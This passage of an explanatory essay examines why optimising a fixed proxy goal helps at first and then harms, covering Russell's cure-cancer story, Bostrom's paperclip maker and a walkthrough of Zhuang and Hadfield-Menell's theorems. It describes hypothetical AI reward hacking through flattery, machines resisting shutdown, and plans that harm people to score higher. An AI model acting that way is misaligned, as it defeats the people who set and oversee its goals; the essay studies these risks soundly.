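# Why Optimising a Single Fixed Goal Tends to Help at First and Then Harm

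## What the claim says and who has made it

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a system that keeps maximising one fixed and slightly wrong goal will often improve things for a while and then make them worse. Much software tries to maximise or minimise a number, as when a route planner cuts journey time or a trading program raises profit. People choose the number because it stands for something they want, but it nearly always does so imperfectly. These writers argue that the imperfection matters more the harder the system optimises.

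The argument applies to AI because engineers usually build AI systems by writing down an objective for the machine to pursue. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, calls this the "standard model" of the field. He adds that the practice is much older and more widespread than AI. Control theorists minimise costs and economists maximise welfare, and they also set the objective before they start.

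### The terms

Pupils, parents and teachers want a school to help children read and reason, get on with other people and stay well. Together, these aims are the school's *true objective*. Nobody can measure all of that, so the ministry sets the school a *proxy objective*, a stated or measured goal that stands in for the true one, such as the average exam mark. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for actions or states that score higher on an objective. In the school, it is the head teacher trying different timetables; in AI, it is usually a training algorithm. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard or how long the optimiser pushes up the proxy. Adding one revision class a week is light pressure, while scrapping sport, music and the lunch break is heavy. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy past the point where the true objective stops rising and begins to fall, as when a twentieth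 weekly hour of drill still raises marks but leaves the children exhausted and sick of books.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them to control the economy. Similarly, exam marks are a fair guide to learning until teachers start teaching to the exam. In this simple form, the law concerns only the measure. High marks become a less reliable sign of learning, but the children may be better or worse educated than before.

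The remaining terms come mostly from AI training. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict how people would rate an output. Developers use it as a proxy objective because they cannot ask a person about every output. For example, a network trained on thousands of human ratings of chatbot answers might give a new answer 7 out of 10. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy in a way its designers did not want, as when a chatbot learns to flatter because flattered raters give higher marks.

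*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an old distribution Q and a new one P, it is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P × log(P/Q). If a chatbot opens one answer in ten with a compliment before training and nine in ten afterwards, the divergence for that choice is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If the rate only doubles, to two in ten, the divergence is about 0.04. Researchers often use KL divergence to gauge optimisation pressure, since a model under heavy pressure usually ends up far from its original distribution.

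Last, a *consequentialist objective* scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. For example, a bargaining program scored only on the final price gains as much from a lie as from a good argument that gets the same price.

### Three claims in one

"It helps at first and then it harms" combines three claims that need different support: optimising the proxy helps at first, it later stops helping, and it finally leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

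A walker makes the differences visible. She wants to reach a village 10 km away, her bearing is 10 degrees off, and she keeps to it whatever happens. Her true objective is to be near the village, and her proxy is distance covered along the bearing. After *s* kilometres her distance from the village, in kilometres, is

$$d(s)=\sqrt{s^2+10^2-20\,s\cos 10^\circ}$$

At first the wrong bearing brings her closer to the village almost as fast as the right one would. After walking 5 km she is 5.15 km from the village, compared with 5 km on a perfect bearing, and she could easily overlook the 150-metre difference. Early progress is therefore very weak evidence that the bearing is right. It also happens only if the error is under 90 degrees, and a proxy that is off by more than that does harm from the start.

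She is closest after 9.85 km, when she misses the village by 1.74 km. Every step after that takes her further away, but the proxy keeps rising steadily because it measures only the distance she has covered. After 19.7 km she is as far from the village as when she set out, and only beyond that point is she worse off than if she had stayed at home. By 30 km she is more than 20 km away.

The second and third claims are easy to confuse, but the second can be true without the third. A school that drills too much may undo half the good it did and still leave its pupils far better off than no school at all. Overoptimisation, as defined above, requires only that the true objective has begun to fall. An experiment that shows overoptimisation therefore supports the second claim, but establishing the third takes further argument or data. The third claim holds for the walker because the plain has no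 edge and she never stops. In many real cases, however, the loss is limited or the proxy reaches a point where it can't rise any further.

With an error of 1 degree instead of 10, she passes within about 175 metres of the village, but she is back at her original distance after 20.0 km, hardly later than the 19.7 km of the worse bearing. With a perfect bearing, she would walk through the village and out the other side. This is a weakness in the analogy, because she misses the village due to the error in her bearing but ends up farther away than she started because she doesn't stop. A system whose goal was the true objective would have no reason to overshoot, since the village would be the highest-scoring place.

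The picture leaves out stopping and correction. If she stops after 9.85 km, she keeps more than four fifths of the possible gain, but she needs some sign of where the village is to know when to stop, and she can't tell this from the distance she has covered. If she instead takes a fresh bearing at every step, and gets it wrong by the same 10 degrees each time, she spirals inward and arrives after 10.15 km, a detour of 150 metres. An error of this size does very little harm when she keeps taking new bearings, so most of the damage comes from never updating the first one.

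The walker's situation is easier than the cases that worry people in two other ways. She can turn round, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. She also has no reason to resist a friend who calls her home, while a capable machine with a fixed goal might have a reason to resist being stopped.

### Who has said what

The worry is at least as old as the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and enjoyed it until he tried to eat. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the lesson to automation in the journal *Science* in 1960. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

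Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known version of the modern argument. In a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that looks as harmless as making paperclips. He generalised the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it "perverse instantiation" when a system satisfies its goal as stated but in a way its makers never intended, and he argued that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

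Nearly all of this supports the third claim and doesn't address the first two, because Bostrom's examples rarely include a long period in which things go well. He does suggest in one passage of the book that more intelligence tends to make weak systems safer, up to a point beyond which it makes them more dangerous. His explanation has little to do with the walker, which drifts away without any strategy. He has in mind a system that strategically behaves well for as long as it is too weak to get away with anything else.

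In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Russell described a mechanism for the harm. He remarked that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. For example, a program that plans bus routes and scores each plan on average speed alone will choose a plan with no stops between the two ends of the line, because every stop takes time and none adds to the score. A variable with no connection to the score, such as the colour of the seats, is not pushed to an extreme in this way.

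Russell's 2022 essay makes a broader claim. Outside laboratories and artificial settings such as a Go board, he writes, there is "very little chance" that people can specify their objectives so completely and correctly that more capable machines are guaranteed to do good by pursuing them. He says this is why people's third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two. In his argument, the dangerous objectives are ones that people give the machines, so the machines need not develop purposes of their own.

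Russell also calls a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable" under the standard model, but the lack of a guarantee does not by itself make harm nearly certain. The remark about extreme values is the natural candidate for the missing step. If it holds widely, even a small omission from the objective can lead to a large loss as the machine gets better at its job. How widely it holds is a question for mathematics and experiment. Russell allows that a fixed objective is acceptable where people can state everything relevant that the machine can affect.

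Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks, came to the argument later, by his own account. He stated it in general terms in a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published by Wiblin and Harris (2022) as *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. He said that if you give a very intelligent system a single goal, "almost whatever goal you give it, something disastrous happens". His example was a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and gets its passenger there covered in vomit and chased by helicopters.

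He argued that a machine with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, could have a reason to defend itself against being switched off even if it did not fear death, because once off it would compute no more digits. He concluded that giving a machine one perfectly defined goal and letting it run was "very wrong-headed".

Tegmark added the claim that optimisation helps at first and then harms to his account in 2023, when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, he compared optimisation to travelling between two places on a slightly wrong heading. The walker example is similar, but its distances and angles are not his. He then cited a colleague's mathematical proof that a system which optimises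 one goal blindly for long enough eventually makes things worse. His example from outside computing was capitalism, which made production more efficient for a long time and later brought environmental destruction and companies powerful enough to capture their own regulators.

The colleague is probably Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who wrote the 2020 paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with Simon Zhuang. The podcast notes to Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* describe the paper's result in terms that match Tegmark's, saying that optimising a proxy first brings people a benefit that turns into a loss over time. This result covers all three claims, but it is a theorem about a model, and an actual system may not meet its assumptions. Such a theorem can't establish the much broader claim that "any goal, pursued for long enough, does harm".

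Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark have made related but separate arguments. Bostrom's is based on what a vastly capable agent would have reason to do, Russell's is based on what optimisation does to variables that the objective omits, and Tegmark's 2023 version relies on someone else's proof. They did not reach their views independently, so their agreement should count for less than it would if they had. Tegmark credits Bostrom and Russell by name, and Russell borrows a phrase from Bostrom near the end of his own essay. Hadfield-Menell told Imbue that he took up the subject when Russell, one of his doctoral advisers, came back from a sabbatical thinking about AI safety.

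## The cure-cancer thought experiment

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines someone telling a superintelligent machine to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours the machine has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

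Nobody in the story wants anything bad, and almost anyone might give the same instruction. The instruction is to cure cancer quickly, but it leaves out consent, the care of people with other illnesses, and how much anyone is willing to pay. Someone giving this job to a research institute would not need to mention these things, because the staff already care about them and would be constrained by law if they did not. Russell makes the same point about fetching coffee in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). Someone who asks for a cup of coffee does not mean that the other person should make it their life's mission and kill everyone else in Starbucks to get it before closing time. People take into account the other things they both care about without being told, but a machine built on the standard model takes into account only what somebody has written into its objective.

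### How the search gets from good plans to bad ones

Suppose that 5,000 people a year develop a certain rare tumour and that a trial of one compound needs 1,000 of them. (These numbers are invented.) If one patient in twenty joins, recruitment takes four years. The machine can speed this up by finding patients whose doctors never mentioned the trial, opening sites near them and explaining the trial in their own language. If half then join, recruitment takes less than five months. So far the machine has only done good, and patients get new drugs years earlier.

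The machine next saves time by enrolling patients whether or not they agree, which cuts recruitment to about ten weeks. Harm begins at this step. The only remaining delay is the wait for people to fall ill, which the machine can end by making them ill.

In this example, better recruitment saves about 43 months and dropping consent saves another ten weeks, so stopping the machine before it dropped consent would keep nearly all of the benefit. But the objective measures only how early the cure arrives, so dropping consent still raises the score. The score doesn't show when the machine has run out of harmless ways to save time.

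The numbers in Russell's story, in which everyone is given tumours, roughly work. Testing four million compounds on 2,000 people each would take eight billion people, about the population of the world. It is much less clear that this plan would be the fastest. A capable system could probably rule out most of the compounds in cell cultures or simulations, and if everyone had cancer, few people would be well enough to run the laboratories. Russell stipulates that the plan is the fastest, but his general point holds even if it isn't, as long as some harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one.

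The example also shows that "it helps at first" can refer to weaker search or to an earlier time. The steps above are ordered by how hard the machine searches. A weak system would find the better recruitment plan and stop there, because it couldn't think of the others or couldn't carry them out. A strong system can compare all the plans before it acts and go straight to the worst one. In Russell's story the good phase lasts for hours, and no patient gets better during it. People would see a long period of benefit, and so have a warning period, only if they used a series of gradually stronger systems or a single system that had to work slowly through the options.

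It is not obvious that the world ends up worse off than it would have been without the machine. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If the plan works and one person in a hundred dies before the cures arrive, about 80 million people die, as many as cancer kills in eight years. The plan therefore saves lives overall if it brings the cure forward by more than eight years, so adding "and keep total deaths as low as possible" to the instruction might not rule it out. Nearly everyone would still call the plan an atrocity, because people also care about not being made ill by force.

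### Patching the goal

The natural response is to add a rule against giving people tumours. The machine then drops that plan and takes the next best one, which might be to enrol everyone who already has cancer in trials. Trials often give clearer results when the comparison group gets no treatment, so the machine withholds existing drugs from half the patients, including men with testicular cancer, which those drugs usually cure. If a new rule says that patients must agree, the machine can buy up the supply of standard drugs, so that patients can get treatment only by joining a trial. If another rule protects the drug supply, the machine can hire away the doctors and laboratories that were working on malaria.

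Russell has told several stories with this structure. In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the goal is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest plan is to get rid of the people who produce it. Somebody adds the rule "don't kill any people", so the machine spends decades using social media to convince everyone that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out without anyone being killed. In the interview with the World Economic Forum, the goal is to make the oceans less acidic, and the machine finds a very efficient reaction that uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. Adding a rule to protect the oxygen leads to a reaction that poisons the fish, and adding a rule to protect the fish still leaves the seaweed unprotected.

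Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, gave Prospect magazine the example of a company that tells a machine to sell more IVF treatment. The machine encourages people to delay having children so that more of them will need IVF later. Rahwan said that only a very villainous person would think of this, but that a machine could arrive at it without its builders knowing. His example is more believable than the others because the machine doesn't need superintelligence, only the ability to place advertisements. The harm is also hard to prevent in advance because it appears years later and each advertisement looks innocent.

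Each of these rules excludes a plan that somebody has already thought of. Russell argues that people will always miss some plans, because they don't list preferences that nothing has ever threatened. He gave the colour of the sky as an example in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). No list of human values includes it, he said, but plenty of people would be upset if someone turned the sky orange with pink stripes. He guessed that an objective with a thousand terms would still lack a million that it ought to have.

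Patching the goal with extra terms does reduce the risk, though, as Russell accepts. In the cancer sequence above, the plans become milder with each rule, from giving everyone tumours to causing a shortage of malaria doctors. In Russell's carbon dioxide story, the plans stay as deadly as before. That difference comes entirely from the storyteller's choices, so stories like these can't show whether patching eventually produces acceptable results, or how many rules it would take.

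### Paperclips and forced smiles

In Bostrom's 2003 essay, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classes this as "infrastructure profusion", meaning that a system converts everything within reach into equipment for its goal, though people often cite it as an example of perverse instantiation. In his own examples of perverse instantiation, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the instruction forbids interfering with the facial muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes into their pleasure centres.

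In the smile cases, somebody chose a bad measure. Smiles usually go with happiness, but the machine finds a way to produce smiles without happiness. The paperclip maker produces real paperclips, and the harm comes from what it uses up to make them. The cancer case is closer to the paperclip case, because the machine finds a real cure and a better definition of "cure" wouldn't prevent the harm.

In the cure-cancer thought experiment, the harm must come from the goal being the only thing that counts, because the goal itself is good. Nearly everyone wants a cure, and it would be enormously valuable. In the paperclip case, a reader can still blame the disaster on whoever picked such a silly goal, since nobody needs that many paperclips.

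Curing cancer, unlike making as many paperclips as possible, is also a job with an end, but a machine might continue past it. Bostrom argues that even a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million, might carry on. It could never completely rule out a miscount, so more checking and more equipment would always be of some use. A cancer machine could likewise keep searching for one last undetected tumour. Bostrom allows that a penalty on large side effects might prevent this. In Russell's story, the harm comes before the cure, so the penalty would have to work much earlier.

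Pinker thinks all these stories are self-refuting. He told Russell that even ordinary artefacts have more than one goal, since a car designed to get from A to B also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. In his view, the stories could come true only if the designers were foolish enough to give an untested system control of the whole planet and the machine was foolish enough to ignore every effect but one. He added that nobody is investing in "super-optimizers tasked with curing cancer and with the power to kidnap people".

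Russell called the number of goals a red herring. Once somebody has settled how to trade off the goals, any list of them gives a single ranking of possible futures, and he thinks people will inevitably leave things out of it. He was also doubtful about testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in how it divided numbers, and a test of a powerful AI system would have to cover everything the system might do in the world.

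Russell is right about the logic, but in his reply he defends a different claim from the one the cancer story illustrates. The story shows an objective with one term going badly wrong. To show that an objective with a thousand well-chosen terms would go equally wrong, Russell needs his separate argument about extreme values. Pinker's remark about kidnapping also points to the story's assumption that the machine can reach every person on Earth. The instruction doesn't give it that power, so people would have to grant it as well, or the machine would have to gain it against their wishes.

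### Would the machine know what people meant?

A machine that can cure cancer presumably knows that people don't want tumours. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing for people.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that the machine may well understand those problems. If the best plan for the stated goal causes them, the goal must have left out something people value, and the machine has no reason to take it into account. Russell relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Making a self-driving car a better driver, Russell writes, won't cause it to start refusing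 addresses that are divisible by 17. Bostrom had answered the objection in the same way in *Superintelligence*. A machine whose final goal is to make people happy may realise that they didn't mean for it to use electrodes, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant.

A salesman on commission can know that a customer doesn't need the extended warranty and still sell it to her, and the better he understands her, the more easily he can do it. Likewise, a machine built to cure cancer that understood people's objections would be better at predicting who would resist and how.

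Telling the machine to stop might not help either. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell says that a machine certain of its objective would see no reason to change an optimal plan because someone cried "stop, you're destroying the world". He adds that many systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) contain no representation of their objective. The reward shapes their behaviour from outside, so they have no internal objective to examine and find mistaken.

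This reply shows that understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not whether the two tend to go together in practice. That depends on how the machine gets its goal. Russell and Bostrom picture a goal that somebody installs separately from the machine's knowledge, like an address typed into a car's navigation system. Asking a chatbot to cure cancer is different, because the chatbot has to use its knowledge of language and people to work out what the request means.

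In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used language models to challenge the older worry. He was writing mainly about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit whose researchers had warned about AI for two decades. As he read them, they thought it would be very hard to produce a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people do, because human values are so complicated. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, could already come close. Anyone who described the tumour plan to it would get the reply that the plan was monstrous, with sensible reasons. Developers therefore had something like the missing function, in a form they could run and inspect, well before anyone had built a superintelligence. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected,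 but he did not say that the whole problem was solved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value, and that the hard part was making it share those values and act on them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. His claim was about what developers can now write down, and a function that exists outside the dangerous system could in principle serve as its objective.

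He is right that this changes the cancer story. The objective permits the tumour plan because it specifies only a cure and a date, and a developer could now use a language model to reject any plan that the model classifies as monstrous. This is a much better patch than a list of rules, because nobody would need to think of the tumours, the drug supply and the malaria doctors in advance.

It is still a patch, however, because a model that agrees with people about ordinary plans may be wrong about very unusual ones, and a powerful search for plans that pass the veto will tend to find the ones it is wrong about. Rahwan's IVF advertisements, for example, might pass if the model judged them one at a time. The model's judgement is itself a proxy objective, so the veto's reliability depends on how well that judgement stays accurate under optimisation pressure. The dispute between Barnett and MIRI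 doesn't settle that, or whether systems trained in the current way maximise any fixed goal at all.

### Is cancer research short of intelligence?

The story also assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine could cure cancer. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, disputes this in the paper *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*. In the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. But she sees realistic uses for AI in developing drugs, running trials and reducing medical bureaucracy.

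One reason to take her seriously is that some facts about a drug take time to appear. However clever researchers are, they have to treat patients and wait ten years to find out whether a drug stops a cancer from returning in that time. They can use a faster measure, such as whether the tumour shrinks, but a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. In his debate with Russell, Pinker similarly said that a machine would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, which can't run faster than the physical processes they test.

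*Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, the Center for Humane Technology's interview with Javorsky, begins with an argument people make against slowing AI development, that if superintelligence would cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is in effect letting patients die. Javorsky's own institute has campaigned for slowing down, so her argument suits its position, but that has no bearing on whether she is right about biology.

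If she is right, the machine's early benefits would be smaller than they seem. It could read the literature in an afternoon and propose millions of compounds, but researchers would still lack the means to find out which of them work. There would then be less reason to accept the risk of building it.

Javorsky's argument does, however, make the harmful phase easier to understand. Russell's machine produces its ideas within hours, and it makes people ill because it lacks data. A shortage of good patient data is one of the obstacles Javorsky describes. If experiments on human bodies are the slow part of cancer research, an objective that rewards only speed pushes the machine hardest to speed up those experiments. Her argument is therefore a reason to think a cure less likely, but not to think the machine safer, since it could do a great deal of harm in trials that never produced a cure.

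### From a story to a probability

In the debate with Pinker, Russell said that Bostrom doesn't regard the paperclip maker as one of the likelier ways for humanity to end. Russell called it a philosophical thought experiment and compared it with the work of G. E. Moore, who objected to defining good as pleasure. It was reasonable for Moore to consider an extreme case, because a general claim has to hold in extreme cases too. The cancer story is likewise a counterexample to the claim that a good goal is safe to give to a very capable machine. For this purpose the story only has to be coherent, and Pinker came close to conceding that it is when he agreed that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace.

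The thought experiment also describes a mechanism whose steps engineers can check for in real systems: the score ignores something, the harmless ways of raising the score run out, and the search moves on to plans that use up whatever the score ignores. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they ask what would happen if the coolant met the water on the other side of a pipe. Russell used that comparison to explain why he talks about disasters he doesn't expect.

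The story is almost no help in judging how likely such an outcome is, and Russell's own statements show that a forecast depends on much else. He told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then restrict the technology or find a way to make it safe. Two years later he wrote that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". The statements are compatible if the later one describes what happens when nobody changes course and the earlier one reflects his expectation that people will. But he can't count on early warnings if a strong system can go straight to its worst plan, as the one in his cancer story does.

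Vivid details can mislead in both directions. Each one makes the story easier to picture but less probable, since the machine would need that exact instruction, that much power and that particular plan. Pinker is surely right that nobody will ever give the whole world tumours to test drugs. But we can infer little from the chance of this one story about the chance that *some* system will do serious harm by the same route, just as we can infer little from the odds against any one lottery ticket about whether somebody will win. To estimate that chance, researchers need to know how often the best plan for an incomplete goal is harmful, which they can't learn from more stories because the writer of a story chooses the plan.

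## A proof that an incomplete goal eventually does harm

A theorem can cover every possible plan, not just the one a storyteller picks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, uses a simple mathematical model of a machine pursuing a goal that leaves something out. It proves that, under certain conditions, the machine will eventually push people's welfare below any given level, however low. This is probably the proof Tegmark had in mind.

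### The model

A human builds a robot to change the world for her, where "human" means any designer and "robot" means any AI system. She cares about *L* attributes of the world, so a state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers. Her utility, *U*(*s*), measures how well that state meets her true objective. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

She can't have as much as she would like of everything, because the attributes compete for resources such as time and money. A constraint function, *C*(*s*), measures the demand on those resources. It increases with every attribute, and only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. Some resources are unused when *C*(*s*) is below zero, but at zero they are all in use, so more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum value, *b<sub>i</sub>*.

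The human would like to give the robot *U* itself, but she cares about too many things to list. Instead she names *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and writes a proxy utility, *Ũ*, that depends only on those and rises with each of them. She wants more of everything in the proxy. The model therefore leaves out cases where a robot produces smiles without happiness, and all the harm comes from the attributes she didn't name, as in the cure-cancer story.

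The robot then moves the world along a continuous path through possible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make one assumption about where the path leads, which they call complete optimisation:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\tilde U\big(s^{(t)}\big)=\sup_{s\,:\,C(s)\le 0}\tilde U(s)$$

The right-hand side is the proxy's upper limit over all possible states, and this limit may be infinite. The left-hand side is the level the proxy keeps returning to, however long the robot runs. So the robot eventually does as well on the proxy as possible, though it may take any route to get there.

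### A feed with four attributes

The paper's own example is a platform that ranks posts and videos. Its designers care about ad revenue (*a*), the quality of engagement (*b*), the diversity of the content (*c*) and the well-being of the community (*d*). Utility is the plain sum of the four, and the constraint limits the sum of their squares:

$$U=a+b+c+d,\qquad a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2\le 100$$

The limit of 100 stands for users' finite attention and the space on their screens. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers set the ranking system to maximise ad revenue and engagement quality. The platform begins with a chronological or random ranking, which does well on diversity and well-being. Suppose it begins at the invented values (1, 1, 7, 7), whose squares add up to 100. If the system treats ad revenue and engagement quality alike, it passes through the following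 states.

| State (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Proxy, *a* + *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute takes more attention than the last. At the start, cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees enough attention to raise ad revenue from 1 to 3.7, which is a very good trade. Near the end, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 raises ad revenue only from 7 to 7.07. The system makes both trades because ad revenue is in the proxy and diversity isn't.

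Utility peaks at 20, the most the constraint allows, then falls below the platform's starting value of 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted their example for every pair of attributes the designers could have named, and in every case utility ended lower than it started.

The loss has a limit here, though. An attribute at −3 adds as much to the sum of squares as one at 3, so pushing an attribute below zero leaves no extra room to raise the others. Even a system that maximised ad revenue alone would stop at (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10.

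### Where the robot comes to rest

Diversity and well-being both end at zero in the table, and Theorem 1 is the general form of that result. Suppose the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute in it. If the robot's path settles down to some final state *s*\*, then every omitted attribute *k* is at its floor there:

$$s^*_k=b_k$$

If the robot has settled in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its floor, it can lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the robot had not maximised the proxy.

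In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that the paper formalises Russell's remark about extreme values. Russell wrote that an optimiser "will often" push the omitted variables to extremes. In the model it always does, because *C* rises with every attribute, so cutting any of them frees resources the robot can use. The model cannot represent attributes without this connection, such as the colour of a bus's seats, which has no effect on the bus's speed.

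Theorem 1 doesn't yet prove any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it unsurprising and note that the final state may not be a bad one. An omitted attribute may matter so little that its minimum is the right level for it, or the minimum may be high enough to be acceptable. For example, a firm that maximises output might cut its canteen budget to the minimum in its union agreement, but if the union bargained well, that is still enough to feed everyone.

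### Loss without limit

A smaller example shows how the loss can grow for ever. There are two attributes, *x* and *y*, with

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y},\qquad x+y\le 0$$

Someone with plenty of *x* gains almost nothing from more of it, while a shortage does increasingly more harm as it grows. Utility is always negative here, but only differences in utility matter. The best possible state is (0, 0), where utility is −2.

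Suppose the proxy is *x* alone and the world starts at (−2, 2), where utility is about −7.5. The robot raises *x* by lowering *y*. Utility rises to −2 at (0, 0), then falls to about −7.5 at (2, −2), −148 at (5, −5), and −22,000 at (10, −10). The robot can always raise *x* further, so utility falls without limit.

Theorem 2 identifies the worlds in which this happens whatever the human leaves out. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set

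$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact. For a set of this kind, that means that all the states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* fit inside a finite box. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put it loosely by saying that if you change the world too much in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or undesirable.

If the condition holds, then for any utility level *u*, any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes, and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a value *B* such that complete optimisation brings utility down to *u* or lower whenever the floor of *k* is below *B*.

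We can follow the proof in the example by taking *u* = −10. A state worth at least −10 can't have *x* or *y* below −2.3, since *e*<sup>2.3</sup> is about 10. The two attributes can't add up to more than zero, so neither can be above 2.3. All the states worth at least −10 therefore lie inside a small triangle, and the proxy has a highest value among them, which is *x* = 2.29.

The robot can raise *x* above 2.29 by letting *y* fall a little further, provided that the floor of *y* is low enough. Because we assume complete optimisation, it eventually will. But 2.29 was the highest value of *x* among all states worth −10 or more, so any state with a higher *x* must be worth less than −10. The same reasoning works for −1,000 or any other level, whatever path the robot takes.

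The proof requires compactness to show that the proxy has a highest value among the good states. If those states extended without limit, the proxy might keep rising without the robot ever having to leave them.

A reader who doubts that losses can be unlimited can still use the proof, because it deals with one level of utility at a time. Applying it to people's starting level is enough to show that they end up worse off than they began.

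If the proxy settles at its upper limit, utility eventually drops to *u* or below and stays there. If the proxy instead keeps returning towards that limit after setbacks, the theorem guarantees only that utility will dip repeatedly, and it may recover between dips.

One NeurIPS reviewer liked the paper's aims but thought Theorem 2 came close to restating its own condition: moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrary damage unless it is possible to move that far without doing such damage. That seems fair. The theorem is still useful because it replaces a vague worry with a condition that someone can check and that some worlds don't meet.

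### A world in which the theorem fails

If the constraint is still *x* + *y* ≤ 0 but utility becomes *U* = *x* + *y*, the human cares only about the total of the two attributes. The allowed states worth at least −10 then form an endless diagonal strip, which includes points such as (1,000, −1,000), so no finite box can contain them all.

A robot that maximises *x* can move from (−2, 2) to (0, 0), then to (5, −5) and onwards for ever, while utility stays at zero. Similarly, if someone asks for as much money as possible in her current account and it all comes out of her savings, she is no poorer, as long as the bank doesn't charge for an overdraft.

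Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be maximised in a way that keeps bringing utility back up to a fixed level. Harm is then no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. In the same world, a robot that moved to (5, −50) would also have raised *x*, but it would have lowered the human's utility by 45.

### Sensitivity

In the failing example, a unit of *y* is always worth a unit of *x*. In the exponential example the exchange gets worse as the robot goes on. The paper measures this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

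$$\text{sensitivity of } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The top of the fraction is how fast utility rises as the attribute increases, and the bottom is how fast the demand on resources rises. Sensitivity is therefore the extra utility per unit of resource when slightly more is allocated to that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as how much the human cares about the attribute in the current state.

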